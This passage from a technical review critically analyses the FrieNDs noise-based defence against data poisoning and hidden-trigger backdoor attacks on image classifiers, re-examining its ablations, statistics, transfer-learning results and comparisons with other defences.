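The defender can also make friendly noise on one network and use it to train another. Liu and colleagues generated it on AlexNet and LeNet, two older and simpler image classifiers, and added it to the training images of a ResNet-18. The attack was again gradient matching with a budget of 16.

| Network used to make the noise | Poison success on ResNet-18 | Test accuracy of ResNet-18 |
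|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 91.52% |
| AlexNet | 0% | 91.27% |
| LeNet | 0% | 91.39% |

Noise made on LeNet reduced ResNet-18's accuracy almost no more than noise made on ResNet-18 itself, which suggests that the two networks tolerate changes in many of the same places. This finding also weakens the objection by Huang and colleagues, since a mismatch between two architectures should be at least as large as one between two stages of the same training run.

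The 0% success rates are harder to interpret because these runs also used Bernoulli noise. A stronger test would give each image the friendly noise made for a different image and keep everything else the same. If accuracy and protection didn't change, fitting the noise to each image would be unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues present transfer mainly as a way to save computation, and say that generating the noise adds almost no computation for larger networks. The defender still has to train the small network for a few epochs and optimise a pattern for every image, but each step takes less time. Using another architecture may also help with images that are already poisoned, because poisons often work less well on architectures they were not made for. A different network's predictions may therefore depend less on the attacker's perturbations, and noise that preserves those predictions would then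 preserve less of the attack.

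## Random noise at every training step, and what each kind of noise contributes

Because friendly noise stays fixed, the model sees the same shifted image in every later epoch and can eventually fit it. FrieNDs therefore also adds random noise, which the defender draws afresh each time an image enters a batch. The model then trains on

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \epsilon_i + \nu_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the stored friendly pattern and $\nu_i$ is the fresh random noise. Liu and colleagues argue that the random part smooths the loss around each image. On a smooth surface the gradient changes little over a short distance, so a small perturbation can no longer bring a poison's gradient close to the target's.

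### Training on an averaged loss

Suppose the random noise is the only defence. At each step, the model lowers its loss at one randomly chosen point near the image. Over many steps, these random choices average out, and training lowers the average loss over the whole neighbourhood:

$$\tilde{L}(x, y, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[L(x+\nu, y, \theta)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\nabla_\theta L(x+\nu, y, \theta)\big] = \nabla_\theta \tilde{L}(x, y, \theta)$$

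In the second equation, the gradient at a noisy image equals, on average, the gradient of the averaged loss. This holds only if the noise is redrawn at every training step. With a single fixed draw, the model would train on one displaced image instead of averaging over many.

In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) described a similar effect in early neural networks, where noise blurs the function the network learns. They warned that averaging over the noise requires presenting the data many more times. In an 80-epoch run, each image gets only 80 draws of noise across 3,072 pixel values, so the averaging around any one image is rough.

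For small noise, a Taylor expansion shows what the averaging adds to the loss:

$$L(x+\nu) \approx L(x) + \nu^\top \nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu^\top \nabla_x^2 L(x)\,\nu$$

Let each pixel's noise have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the other pixels. The middle term then averages to zero. In the last term, the products of noise on different pixels also average to zero, which leaves only the diagonal of the Hessian $\nabla_x^2 L$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels:

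$$\tilde{L}(x) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(x)\big)$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss along every pixel axis. Averaging lowers the loss at the top of a peak, where the curvature is negative, and raises it at the bottom of a valley, where the curvature is positive.

The usual reference for this result is Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, although he credits the expansion for squared error to earlier work by Webb. Bishop's own contribution was to simplify the added term. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss and class scores $z_k$, the Hessian has two parts:

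$$\nabla_x^2 L = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J + \sum_k \big(p_k - e_{y,k}\big)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k$$

The first part is the matrix $H$ from the analysis of friendly noise, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each pixel. The second part depends on the model's errors. Bishop showed, for squared error and a two-class form of cross-entropy, that the error-dependent terms vanish at the minimum of the averaged loss, up to order $\sigma^2$, which leaves a penalty on the sensitivity of the outputs. Random noise therefore makes training reduce the model's sensitivities, whereas friendly noise is fitted to the ones the model already has.

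Bishop's simplification assumes a very large dataset and a network flexible enough to match the average label at every input. It requires the average error at each input to be small, but individual examples can still have large errors. A poison the model has not yet fitted is a single image with a large error, so the second part of the Hessian can matter a great deal for that image.

The small-noise formula can also miss a peak. ResNet-18 uses ReLU units, so with its normalisation values held fixed, its scores are linear within small regions of pixel space and the cross-entropy loss is convex inside each region. A peak can therefore only occur where regions meet. The Hessian at a single point does not reflect such a peak nearby, but the full average $\tilde{L}$ does.

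### How much of a bump survives

A bump with a simple shape shows how strongly averaging can flatten the loss. Suppose the loss around a point $c$ in $d$ dimensions is $h\,e^{-\|x-c\|^2/2w^2}$, where $h$ is the bump's height and $w$ its width. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the height after averaging is

$$h\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

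When the bump is as wide as the noise, averaging over the noise leaves 71% of the bump's height in one dimension but 3% in ten. In more dimensions, a noisy image is more likely to miss the bump in at least one of them. If the attacker's gradient match held only inside such a bump, it would largely disappear from the averaged gradient.

The small-noise formula is badly wrong for this bump. It predicts a remaining height of $h(1 - d\sigma^2/2w^2)$, which is 50% of $h$ in one dimension and an impossible −400% in ten. The formula is accurate only when the bump is much wider than the noise. With ten dimensions and $w = 10\sigma$, it gives 95.0%, and the exact answer is 95.1%.

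Real high-loss regions may not look like this. If the loss varies along only one of the ten directions, 71% of the height remains, as in one dimension. If a bump varies in all ten directions but is three times as wide as the noise, 59% remains. The number of directions in which the high-loss region around a poison is narrow therefore matters more than the number of pixels, but Liu and colleagues do not measure how many such directions there are.

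The noise also does not simply cancel the attacker's perturbation. Random noise with a standard deviation of 16 is about as long as a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16 on every pixel value, but nearly all of the noise points in other directions, and its component along the attacker's perturbation has a standard deviation of only 16. If the class scores were linear in the pixels, the noise would leave their average unchanged, including whatever the attacker's perturbation had added. Noise can weaken a poison only if the poison's effect depends on the exact values of many pixels at once. Under the sharp-region explanation, poisons do have this dependence, but the smoothing argument is based on assuming it, not proving it.

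### Three distributions with the same amplitude

Liu and colleagues try three kinds of random noise, each with an amplitude $\mu$. Bernoulli noise changes every pixel value by $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, with equal probability. Uniform noise is equally likely to take any value between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, so its variance is $\mu^2/3$ and its standard deviation is about $0.58\mu$. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve.

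| Random noise | Standard deviation at $\mu = 16$ | Standard deviation at $\mu = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 16 | 32 |
| Uniform | 9.2 | 18.5 |
| Gaussian, if $\mu$ is the standard deviation | 16 | 32 |

The last row needs its condition because the paper writes the Gaussian as $\mathcal{N}(0, \mu)$, where the second number is conventionally the variance. A variance of 32 would mean a standard deviation of 5.7 on the 0–255 scale, so Gaussian noise would be by far the mildest of the three and should have reduced accuracy the least. In the experiments, it reduced accuracy almost exactly as much as Bernoulli noise did, so $\mu$ is probably the standard deviation.

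In the small-noise formula, the smoothing depends only on the noise's variance, so uniform noise smooths the loss a third as much as Bernoulli noise with the same $\mu$.

In the main text, Liu and colleagues also explain the differences by writing that Bernoulli and Gaussian noise "target a smaller number of pixels" but change those pixels more, while uniform noise affects all pixels similarly. By their definition, however, Bernoulli noise changes every pixel value by the same amount. In the supplement, they say only that Bernoulli and Gaussian noise make larger changes to individual pixels, which is closer to the definitions.

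### What happened when each part was used alone

To separate the effects of friendly and random noise, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on their 20 gradient-matching datasets with a budget of 16. They set the bound to 32 when using friendly noise alone and $\mu$ to 32 when using random noise alone. In the combined versions, they set both to 16.

The third column of the table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change to a pixel value, which measures the total amount of noise. It is calculated from the definitions, assuming that $\mu$ is the Gaussian's standard deviation. For the combined versions, the value is a range because the paper does not report the average size of the friendly noise.

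| Noise | Amplitude | RMS change | Poison success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 75% | 93.50% |
| Friendly only | 32 | at most 32 | 10% | 91.73% |
| Uniform only | 32 | 18.5 | 0% | 91.61% |
| Bernoulli only | 32 | 32 | 5% | 89.31% |
| Gaussian only | 32 | 32 | 0% | 89.46% |
| FrieNDs-U | 16 + 16 | 9.2 to 18.5 | 5% | 91.91% |
| FrieNDs-B | 16 + 16 | 16 to 22.6 | 0% | 91.52% |
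| FrieNDs-G | 16 + 16 | 16 to 22.6 | 0% | 91.50% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that Bernoulli and Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by over 4 percentage points when used without friendly noise, but by only about 2 when combined with it, and protected about equally well either way. They conclude that friendly noise and random noise work best together.

The results for uniform noise do not fit that conclusion. Uniform noise alone stopped every attack and gave an accuracy of 91.61%, slightly above FrieNDs-B and FrieNDs-G. FrieNDs-U let one attack succeed and was 0.30 points more accurate, but its accuracy has a reported error of 0.28 points. On these results, a defender facing gradient matching could skip the friendly noise, and the computation needed to make it, and lose almost no accuracy.

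The combined versions may also be more accurate simply because they add less noise, and not because the friendly part avoids sensitive pixels. Bernoulli noise alone has an RMS change of 32, while FrieNDs-B has at most 22.6. Across the random and combined rows, accuracy falls as the amount of noise rises, from 91.91% for FrieNDs-U to about 89.4% for the two largest kinds. Uniform noise alone has the same RMS change that FrieNDs-U would have if the friendly noise reached its bound on every pixel, and their accuracies are close.

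The comparison does not include random noise alone at an amplitude of 16. If Bernoulli noise of 16 stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy no more than FrieNDs-B does, the friendly noise would be unnecessary in this setting, whereas if many attacks still succeeded, the friendly noise would be contributing meaningfully to the defence. Friendly noise stopped most of the attacks without any random noise, so it does have an effect of its own.

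Some of the protection may come from changing the training at all, rather than from either kind of noise in particular. The attacker made these poisons for a network trained without noise, and poisons often work less well when the victim trains differently from what the attacker expected. Random crops and flips also weakened gradient matching until the attacker prepared for them. But not every change in training helps the defender, and Cut-Out did not help in the tests by He and colleagues.

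### What 20 datasets can decide

The differences between most rows come down to one or two training runs. If the true success rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 independent runs is $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at the one-sided 95% level:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$$

The same method gives an upper limit of 21.6% for one success in 20 and 28.3% for two.

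The gap between friendly noise alone and FrieNDs-B is two successes against none. Suppose the defences were equally good and the two successes fell at random among the 40 runs. The chance that both would land in the friendly-noise group is

$$\binom{20}{2}\Big/\binom{40}{2} = \frac{190}{780} \approx 24\%$$

A gap this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about half the time. With 20 runs each, a defence would have to let through at least five attacks for this test to distinguish it from one that let through none. The results still show that noise helps against these poisons. Even friendly noise alone cut successful attacks from 15 to two, and under the same test the probability of a fall that large by chance is below 1 in 10,000.

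The paper's error margins make the results look more precise than they are. For friendly noise alone, Liu and colleagues report a poison success rate of 10% with an error of 2.01 points. That error equals $q(1-q)/\sqrt{20}$, where $q$ is the success rate, but the standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/20}$, or 6.7 points.

A study would need about 80 poisoned datasets per defence to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from zero. Liu and colleagues report that one training run with FrieNDs takes 37 minutes. At that rate, training would take about 49 hours per defence, plus the time needed to make the poisons.

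### An earlier test in which random noise failed

Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small random noise failed to stop poisoning and reduced accuracy. The test comes from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), which mainly proposes training against simulated poisons and includes random noise as a "sanity check". They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 16, the attacker's full budget.

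With this noise, the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell only from 100% to 90%, and test accuracy fell from 91.97% to 90.45%. The drop in success is again two runs out of 20, so the noise may have had no effect on the attack.

The noise was as large as the random part of FrieNDs-B, which also uses Bernoulli noise of 16, but half the amplitude that Liu and colleagues used for random noise alone. The smaller amplitude could explain some of the difference, but the type of attack and how much of the model was trained are probably more important. Geiping's group tested a feature-space attack on a victim who trained only the last layer, while the ablation used gradient matching on a victim who trained every layer.

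A frozen feature extractor limits what noise can do. When the victim trains from scratch, the averaged loss pushes all the layers to become less sensitive to pixel changes, but when only the last layer trains, the extractor stays as sensitive as it was. Geiping and colleagues similarly note that this setting is hard for robust training methods because they control less of the model. Bullseye Polytope also relies on the centre of many poisons' features, which stays close to the target if random noise scatters each poison's features roughly evenly around their original position.

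FrieNDs-B did better than this in a similar setting, cutting the success of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 35%. This is the closest available comparison between Bernoulli noise of 16 with and without friendly noise, and it suggests that friendly noise can help. However, accuracy fell by almost 13 points with FrieNDs-B and by only 1.5 points in the earlier test. The two papers also trained their models differently, so friendly noise may not be the only reason for the gap.

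### Noise with a formal guarantee

An earlier defence, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), combines random noise with mathematical limits on how much poisons can change a model. It averages $k$ training images and, in the same way, their labels, which is a form of Mix-Up. It also adds Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

The guarantee uses differential privacy. A procedure has privacy level $\epsilon_{\text{DP}}$ if changing one example multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\epsilon_{\text{DP}}}$. For $T$ mixed images and Laplace noise of scale $b$, Borgnia and colleagues prove that

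$$\epsilon_{\text{DP}} \le \frac{T}{k\,b}$$

where they have scaled the data so that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. Mixing $k$ images improves the guarantee at least $k$ times because each original image contributes only $1/k$ of the average, so less noise is enough to hide it.

To connect privacy with poisoning, they use a theorem by Ma and colleagues. Let $J$ be the attacker's expected cost, a non-negative number that is lower when the trained model is closer to what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes $l$ examples, the cost on the poisoned data $D'$ and the clean data $D$ satisfies

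$$J(D') \ge e^{-l\,\epsilon_{\text{DP}}}\, J(D)$$

With 500 poisons, the usual number on CIFAR-10, guaranteeing even half of the original cost would require $\epsilon_{\text{DP}}$ to be at most 0.0014. The noise used in the experiments is far too weak to achieve this. The proof also contains a tighter bound than $T/(kb)$. For 50,000 mixed images, $k = 4$ and a noise scale of 16/255, this bound gives an $\epsilon_{\text{DP}}$ of about 210, and rescaling the pixels as the theorem requires would make it far larger. The guarantee is therefore practically meaningless for attacks of this size. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that the method protects better in practice than the theory predicts, and suggest that this is because the theory covers the worst case.

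Their experiments support the use of noise more strongly than the proof does. They tested gradient matching with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16, training ResNet-18 from scratch, and let the attacker adapt to the defence. When the defence mixed four images, the attack succeeded 5% of the time if the attacker did not expect the mixing and 55% if they did. The best method without noise was MaxUp, which makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Adapted attacks succeeded against it 20% of the time. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 16, which has a standard deviation of about 23, reduced this to zero.

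## Results against attacks on a single chosen image

Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that FrieNDs "breaks" several kinds of poisoning attack with "the slightest drop" in performance. No gradient matching attack succeeded in 20 runs on networks trained from scratch, which supports the first part of the claim for that attack. Three other targeted attacks still succeeded 20% to 35% of the time against the defence, and for two of them the defended model also lost about 13 points of accuracy.

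### Gradient matching against a network trained from scratch

The main test uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a budget of 16. The attacker prepares the poisons for random crops and flips, but not for noise. Liu and colleagues trained for 80 epochs, twice as long as in the earlier tests they followed, because 40 epochs gave an accuracy of only 92.01%.

FrieNDs was compared with several existing defences. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Activation clustering splits the internal activations of each class into two groups and discards the smaller one. Adversarial poisoning, by Geiping and colleagues, trains the model against simulated poisons, and the number after its name indicates its strength.

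| Defence | Poison success | Test accuracy | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% | not reported |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 93.72% | 2:55 |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 92.03% | 2:37 |
| Activation clustering | 45% | 87.69% | 1:01 |
| Adversarial poisoning, 0.25 | 15% | 93.27% | 2:39 |
| Adversarial poisoning, 0.5 | 10% | 92.83% | 3:41 |
| Adversarial poisoning, 0.75 | 0% | 91.29% | 4:30 |
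| Differentially private training | 5% | 75.70% | 0:38 |
| EPIC | 0% | 90.04% | 0:48 |
| FrieNDs-B | 0% | 91.52% | 0:37 |

FrieNDs-B was the most accurate of the three defences in the table that stopped every attack. It led the strongest adversarial poisoning by only 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.28-point error that Liu and colleagues report for FrieNDs-B alone. It led EPIC by 1.48 points, which is too much for an error of that size to explain.

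Adversarial poisoning at a weaker strength of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, about a third of the drop with FrieNDs-B. Two attacks succeeded against it, but with 20 datasets that is too few to distinguish from none. The clearest advantage of FrieNDs-B over adversarial poisoning is therefore speed. It finished in 37 minutes on one graphics processor, while adversarial poisoning took four to seven times as long.

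The table does not list a time for undefended training, so it does not show directly how much time the noise adds. If making the friendly noise takes about as much computation as 20 epochs, an ordinary 80-epoch run would take roughly 30 minutes and the defence would add about seven minutes.

The loss of accuracy is the larger drawback. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a fall from 93.50% to 91.52% means 848 mistakes instead of 650, or 30% more. With a budget of 8, FrieNDs-B cut poison success from 50% to 0% and lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, from 93.55% to 91.55%. One would expect similar losses from a defence that changes every image by a similar amount however strong the attack is. A developer whose data contain no poisons would presumably lose about as much accuracy.

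### MetaPoison

FrieNDs-B did less well against MetaPoison, the attack that simulates the victim's next training steps. With a budget of 8, it reduced poison success from 45% to 20%. At the same budget, it reduced the success of gradient matching from a similar rate to zero.

Even this reduction may not all be due to the noise. Liu and colleagues followed earlier work in running the undefended MetaPoison test without random crops and flips, but they used them in the defended test. As they acknowledge, this difference explains why accuracy appears to rise under the defence, from 87.61% to 90.82%. Crops and flips can also weaken an attack, as they did with gradient matching when the attacker had not prepared for them. No run used crops and flips without noise, so the two effects cannot be separated. If both rates come from 20 datasets, the attack worked nine times without the defence and four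 times with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 18% of such comparisons.

The way MetaPoison makes its poisons suggests one reason why noise might weaken it less. For a single small training step,

$$L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \bar{L}\big) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}},\, \nabla \bar{L} \big\rangle$$

An attacker who lowers the left-hand side raises the inner product of the two gradients. Unlike the cosine in gradient matching, the inner product grows with the gradients' length as well as their alignment. MetaPoison can therefore succeed with poisons whose gradients are long but only moderately aligned, and such poisons might be less affected when noise disturbs the alignment. Liu and colleagues did not test this, which would require measuring the poisons' gradients with and without noise.

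### When only the last layer is trained

In the transfer-learning tests, Liu and colleagues reset the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only that layer, again with 1% poisons and a budget of 16.

| Attack | Poison success, undefended | Poison success, FrieNDs-B | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, FrieNDs-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 35% | 92.13% | 79.35% |
| Feature collision | 100% | 30% | 92.12% | 79.07% |

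These are large reductions from a worst-case starting point, but an attack that works in about one run out of three is still effective. The model also made about 2.6 times as many mistakes on ordinary images. These numbers do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the defence makes both attacks "ineffective" with "only a slight decrease" in performance. The section on transfer learning gives the success rates but does not discuss the loss of accuracy.

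A fixed feature extractor may explain both problems, although no experiment in the paper tests this. Let $\epsilon$ be the friendly noise on an image and $\nu$ the random noise. The features that the last layer receives during training can be written as

$$\phi(x+\epsilon+\nu) = \phi(x) + m(x) + r$$

where $m(x)$ is the average shift that the noise causes in the features and $r$ is random scatter that averages to zero. A frozen extractor cannot learn to reduce either term, so the last layer can only give less weight to the features that the noise disturbs most.

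The shift matters because the defence adds noise to training images but not to test images. If the last layer uses a single feature, which is around 1 for ships and around −1 for frogs, and noise raises it by 0.8 for both, training puts the boundary between the classes at about 0.8 instead of 0. The model then classifies a noise-free test image of a ship with a feature value of 0.7 as a frog.

The same shift could also provide the protection. Random scatter largely averages out over Bullseye Polytope's 500 poisons, but a shift shared by the poisons moves their centre away from the target, which has no added noise. If so, stronger noise would protect better but lower accuracy, because it would also move the training images further from ordinary test images.

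The order of the steps may have added to the loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not report whether they made the friendly noise before or after resetting the last layer. If they made it afterwards, they fitted it to the predictions of a layer with random weights, and such noise could disturb features that the trained layer later needs. Bernoulli noise alone reduced accuracy far less in the earlier test by Geiping and colleagues, which is consistent with the friendly noise having caused most of the loss here. Training the last layer briefly before making the friendly noise would avoid the problem but would give the poisons time to take effect.

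*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a different defence, provides some evidence that freezing matters. It reports results for FrieNDs against Bullseye Polytope when the victim fine-tunes the network. FrieNDs cut poison success from 46% to 8% and accuracy from 89.84% to 87.82%, a loss of 2 points instead of 13. However, the attack was also much weaker without the defence, so freezing is not the only difference between the two tests.

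Other defences can protect a model in transfer learning without a large loss of accuracy. In a transfer-learning test by Han and colleagues at a budget of 16, EPIC cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 15%, while accuracy stayed at about 94.6%. They did not test FrieNDs, and success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly. Feature collision, for example, succeeded in only 25% of their undefended runs but in 100% of those by Liu and colleagues. The 30% that remained under FrieNDs-B is higher than the undefended rate in the tests by Han and colleagues.

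### Repeating the gradient-matching test

The strongest original result, a 0% success rate for the gradient matching attack, also appears in two later papers by other groups. All three tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned.

| Paper | Poison success, undefended | Poison success, FrieNDs | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, FrieNDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 75% | 0% | 93.50% | 91.52% |
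| Huang and colleagues | 85% | 0% | 91.97% | 88.49% |
| Branch and colleagues | 44% | 0% | 94.84% | 91.15% |

Huang and colleagues repeated the test of FrieNDs-B themselves, using the original noise levels, 20 poisoned datasets they had generated and 40 epochs of training. They were promoting a competing method, which makes a favourable result for FrieNDs more convincing. Five attacks succeeded against EPIC in the same test, although its designers had reported none in a similar setting. EPIC's accuracy was almost the same as that of FrieNDs-B, so the advantage of FrieNDs-B here was in protection, whereas in the original comparison it was in accuracy.

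Branch and colleagues do not say whether they reran FrieNDs or copied its figures, so their row may not be an independent test. If it is, it could be more informative than the others because it may rest on more runs. Another defence in the same column has a success rate of 1%, which requires at least 100 runs. Zero successes in 100 runs would put the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, compared with 14% for 20 runs.

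The accuracy results are less favourable. FrieNDs lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in the test by Huang and colleagues and by 3.7 points in the figures from Branch and colleagues, nearly twice the loss that Liu and colleagues reported. The shorter training in the test by Huang and colleagues may explain part of the difference there, because noisy images probably take longer to learn from. An estimate of 2 points is therefore optimistic for the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10.

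The protected network was a ResNet-18 in all of these tests, even when the friendly noise came from AlexNet or LeNet, so the tests do not show whether the defence protects other architectures.

### Larger images

Huang and colleagues also tested friendly noise on TinyImageNet, whose 64-by-64 images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. They used 25,000 training images from 50 classes and again attacked a ResNet-18 with gradient matching at a budget of 16. Without a defence, the attack worked in 18 of 20 runs and accuracy was 61.32%.

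Huang and colleagues tested only part of the FrieNDs defence, using the fixed friendly pattern without fresh random noise during training. They left a set of reference images unchanged and chose a noise bound, never below 16, that brought accuracy as close as possible to that of their own method. In some tests, the reference set contained poisons, which therefore received no noise. The fairest comparison uses the tests in which every reference image was clean, so that every poison received noise. Each range below covers three such tests, which kept 10%, 20% and 30% of the clean images as references.

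| Dataset | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, friendly noise only | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, friendly noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17 of 20 | 1 to 4 of 20 | 91.97% | 90.55% to 90.90% |
| TinyImageNet | 18 of 20 | 15 to 17 of 20 | 61.32% | 59.17% to 60.19% |

Friendly noise stopped most attacks on the smaller images but almost none on the larger ones, and it reduced accuracy by a similar amount on both. Fixed Gaussian noise did no better on TinyImageNet, where 16 to 18 attacks succeeded.

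Stronger noise helped somewhat. When Huang and colleagues chose the reference images with an automatic detector, they compared the methods at lower accuracies. Friendly noise left seven successful attacks at 54.91% accuracy and 14 at 58.69%. The detector had let some poisons into the reference set, so the same noise might have stopped more attacks if it had covered every poison. Even so, a developer would have had to give up more than 6 points of accuracy to stop about two thirds of the attacks.

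Image size may not be the main reason for the poor results, because the attack was also more concentrated. In both datasets, the attacker altered 1% of the training images, all from the class whose label the target was meant to receive. That was 10% of the class in CIFAR-10 (500 of 5,000 images) but half of it in this version of TinyImageNet (250 of 500). The TinyImageNet model therefore had far fewer clean examples of the class to learn from, and more poisons could fail without stopping the attack. Poisoning 10% of the target class in TinyImageNet would show how much of the difference comes from the images themselves. Adding fresh random noise would show whether the full defence does better than its fixed part.

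## Results against hidden-trigger backdoors, and against attackers who expect the noise

A hidden-trigger backdoor is more useful to an attacker than a targeted attack, because it works on many images instead of one known photograph. FrieNDs weakened Sleeper Agent, the main attack of this kind, but the backdoor still worked on a fifth to a third of patched images.

### The main Sleeper Agent test

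Liu and colleagues made 24 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisons and a budget of 16. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 40 epochs, then counted how many of 1,000 patched test images received the attacker's label. The table includes two defences not yet described. Strong augmentation alters the training images more heavily than crops and flips do. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) selects images with unusually low loss early in training and then makes the model unlearn them.

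| Defence | Backdoor success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48% | 91.56% |
| Strong augmentation | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| ABL (85 epochs) | 67.21% | 81.33% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| EPIC-0.1 (10% medoids) | 23.93% | 89.56% |
| EPIC-0.2 (20% medoids) | 9.10% | 86.21% |
| FrieNDs-U | 34.53% | 90.36% |
| FrieNDs-G | 22.99% | 89.87% |
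| FrieNDs-B | 21.52% | 89.76% |

FrieNDs-B cut the attack's success rate by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. EPIC-0.2 cut the success rate further, but its models made 63% more mistakes on ordinary images than undefended models did, compared with 21% more for FrieNDs-B. EPIC-0.1 did about as well as FrieNDs-B on both measures.

FrieNDs-U protected least and kept the most accuracy, as expected from the smaller variance of uniform noise. Liu and colleagues did not test either friendly noise or random noise on its own against Sleeper Agent, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Uniform noise alone was enough against gradient matching, but it may not be enough against Sleeper Agent.

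The paper gives errors of 7.58 to 9.71 points for the undefended and FrieNDs success rates. These errors match a simple formula, where $q$ is the average success rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{24}}, \qquad \text{for example} \quad \sqrt{\frac{0.2152 \times 0.7848}{24}} \approx 8.39\%$$

This would be the standard error if the backdoor worked on every patched image in some models and on none in the others. If success varied less from model to model, the true error would be smaller, so the reported figures are close to an upper limit. Even at that limit, the fall from 83.48% to 21.52% is more than five standard errors. The 13-point gap between FrieNDs-B and FrieNDs-U is about one standard error, so the test does not establish which type of noise is better.

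The average also doesn't show how the remaining successes are distributed across models, which matters if an attacker can try more than once. If the backdoor worked on a random 21.52% of images in every model, an attacker with ten patched images would fool a given model at least once about 91% of the time. If it worked on nearly all images in a fifth of the models and on none in the rest, further attempts would barely increase the attacker's chance of success. Liu and colleagues do not report results for individual models.

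### A second result, probably from longer training

Elsewhere in the paper, a table comparing attacks gives less favourable numbers for Sleeper Agent. FrieNDs-B cut the attack's success rate from 91.72% to 31.20%, and accuracy fell from 93.36% to 91.31%. The paper's discussion of Sleeper Agent mentions only the more favourable result.

The table does not list the number of training epochs for these models, but 80 is more likely than 40. The undefended accuracy of 93.36% is close to the 93.50% from the 80-epoch gradient-matching runs and well above the 91.56% from the 40-epoch backdoor runs. The paper's standard schedule also last lowers the learning rate at epoch 70.

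On that reading, the defence removed 74% of the attack's success after 40 epochs of training and 66% after 80. Chance could explain the difference, given the size of the errors. Longer training could also give the model more time to fit the poisons despite the noise, since the friendly pattern stays fixed for 75 epochs instead of 35. The 80-epoch result is probably the better guide for a developer, who would have little reason to stop at 40 epochs, when accuracy is lower.

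### Why this backdoor might survive the noise

Gradient matching failed in all 20 runs against FrieNDs-B with the same dataset, network, number of poisons and budget. If its true success rate had been 31.20%, the backdoor's rate, the chance of 20 failures would have been about 0.06%, so the two attacks do seem to differ. But this does not show that backdoors in general survive noise better than single-image attacks, because MetaPoison targets one image and still succeeded 20% of the time.

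One measured difference is that Sleeper Agent was stronger before any defence, at 91.72% against 75% for gradient matching. It may also have poisons to spare. Souri and colleagues varied the number of poisons on CIFAR-10 without a defence:

| Poisoned images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24.71% |
| 100 | 49.76% |
| 250 | 72.48% |
| 400 | 81.44% |
| 500 | 85.27% |

An attacker could lose half the poisons and still fool the model on nearly three quarters of patched images. The 21.52% success rate that remained under FrieNDs-B is close to what 50 undisturbed poisons achieve. This comparison is rough, because noise probably weakens many poisons partly rather than disabling nine out of ten completely. Gradient matching may tolerate the loss of fewer poisons, since only about 40 of its 500 made the attack work in the EPIC experiments.

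Other possible reasons are conjecture. Sleeper Agent's poisons match a gradient averaged over many patched images, which may depend less on fine pixel details than a single target's gradient does. The attacker's retraining, which strengthens Sleeper Agent when there is no noise, may also help it withstand noise. The attacker also adds the patch to test images at full strength, so even a weakly learned link between the patch and the label might be enough for the model to misclassify some of them.

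In tests by He and colleagues, Mix-Up weakened Sleeper Agent at least as much as it weakened gradient matching, and SAM weakened only Sleeper Agent. Sleeper Agent therefore does not resist every change in training better than gradient matching does. To test the averaging idea directly, one could make poisons for one patched image, for ten, and for the whole source class, using the same image selection and retraining each time, and compare how well each set survives the same noise.

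### Attacks that put the trigger in the training images

Unlike Sleeper Agent, which keeps its trigger out of the training set, Narcissus, a 2023 attack, hides the trigger in the training images. The attacker uses a substitute network to optimise one faint pattern, then adds it to correctly labelled images of the class they want the model to predict. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern, often at greater strength, to images of other classes.

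Sleeper Agent's poisons have to imitate the gradients of patched images that are not in the training set. Narcissus puts the trigger in training images that carry the target label, so the model can learn the link directly. A defence that weakens Sleeper Agent by disturbing the gradient match may therefore not weaken Narcissus.

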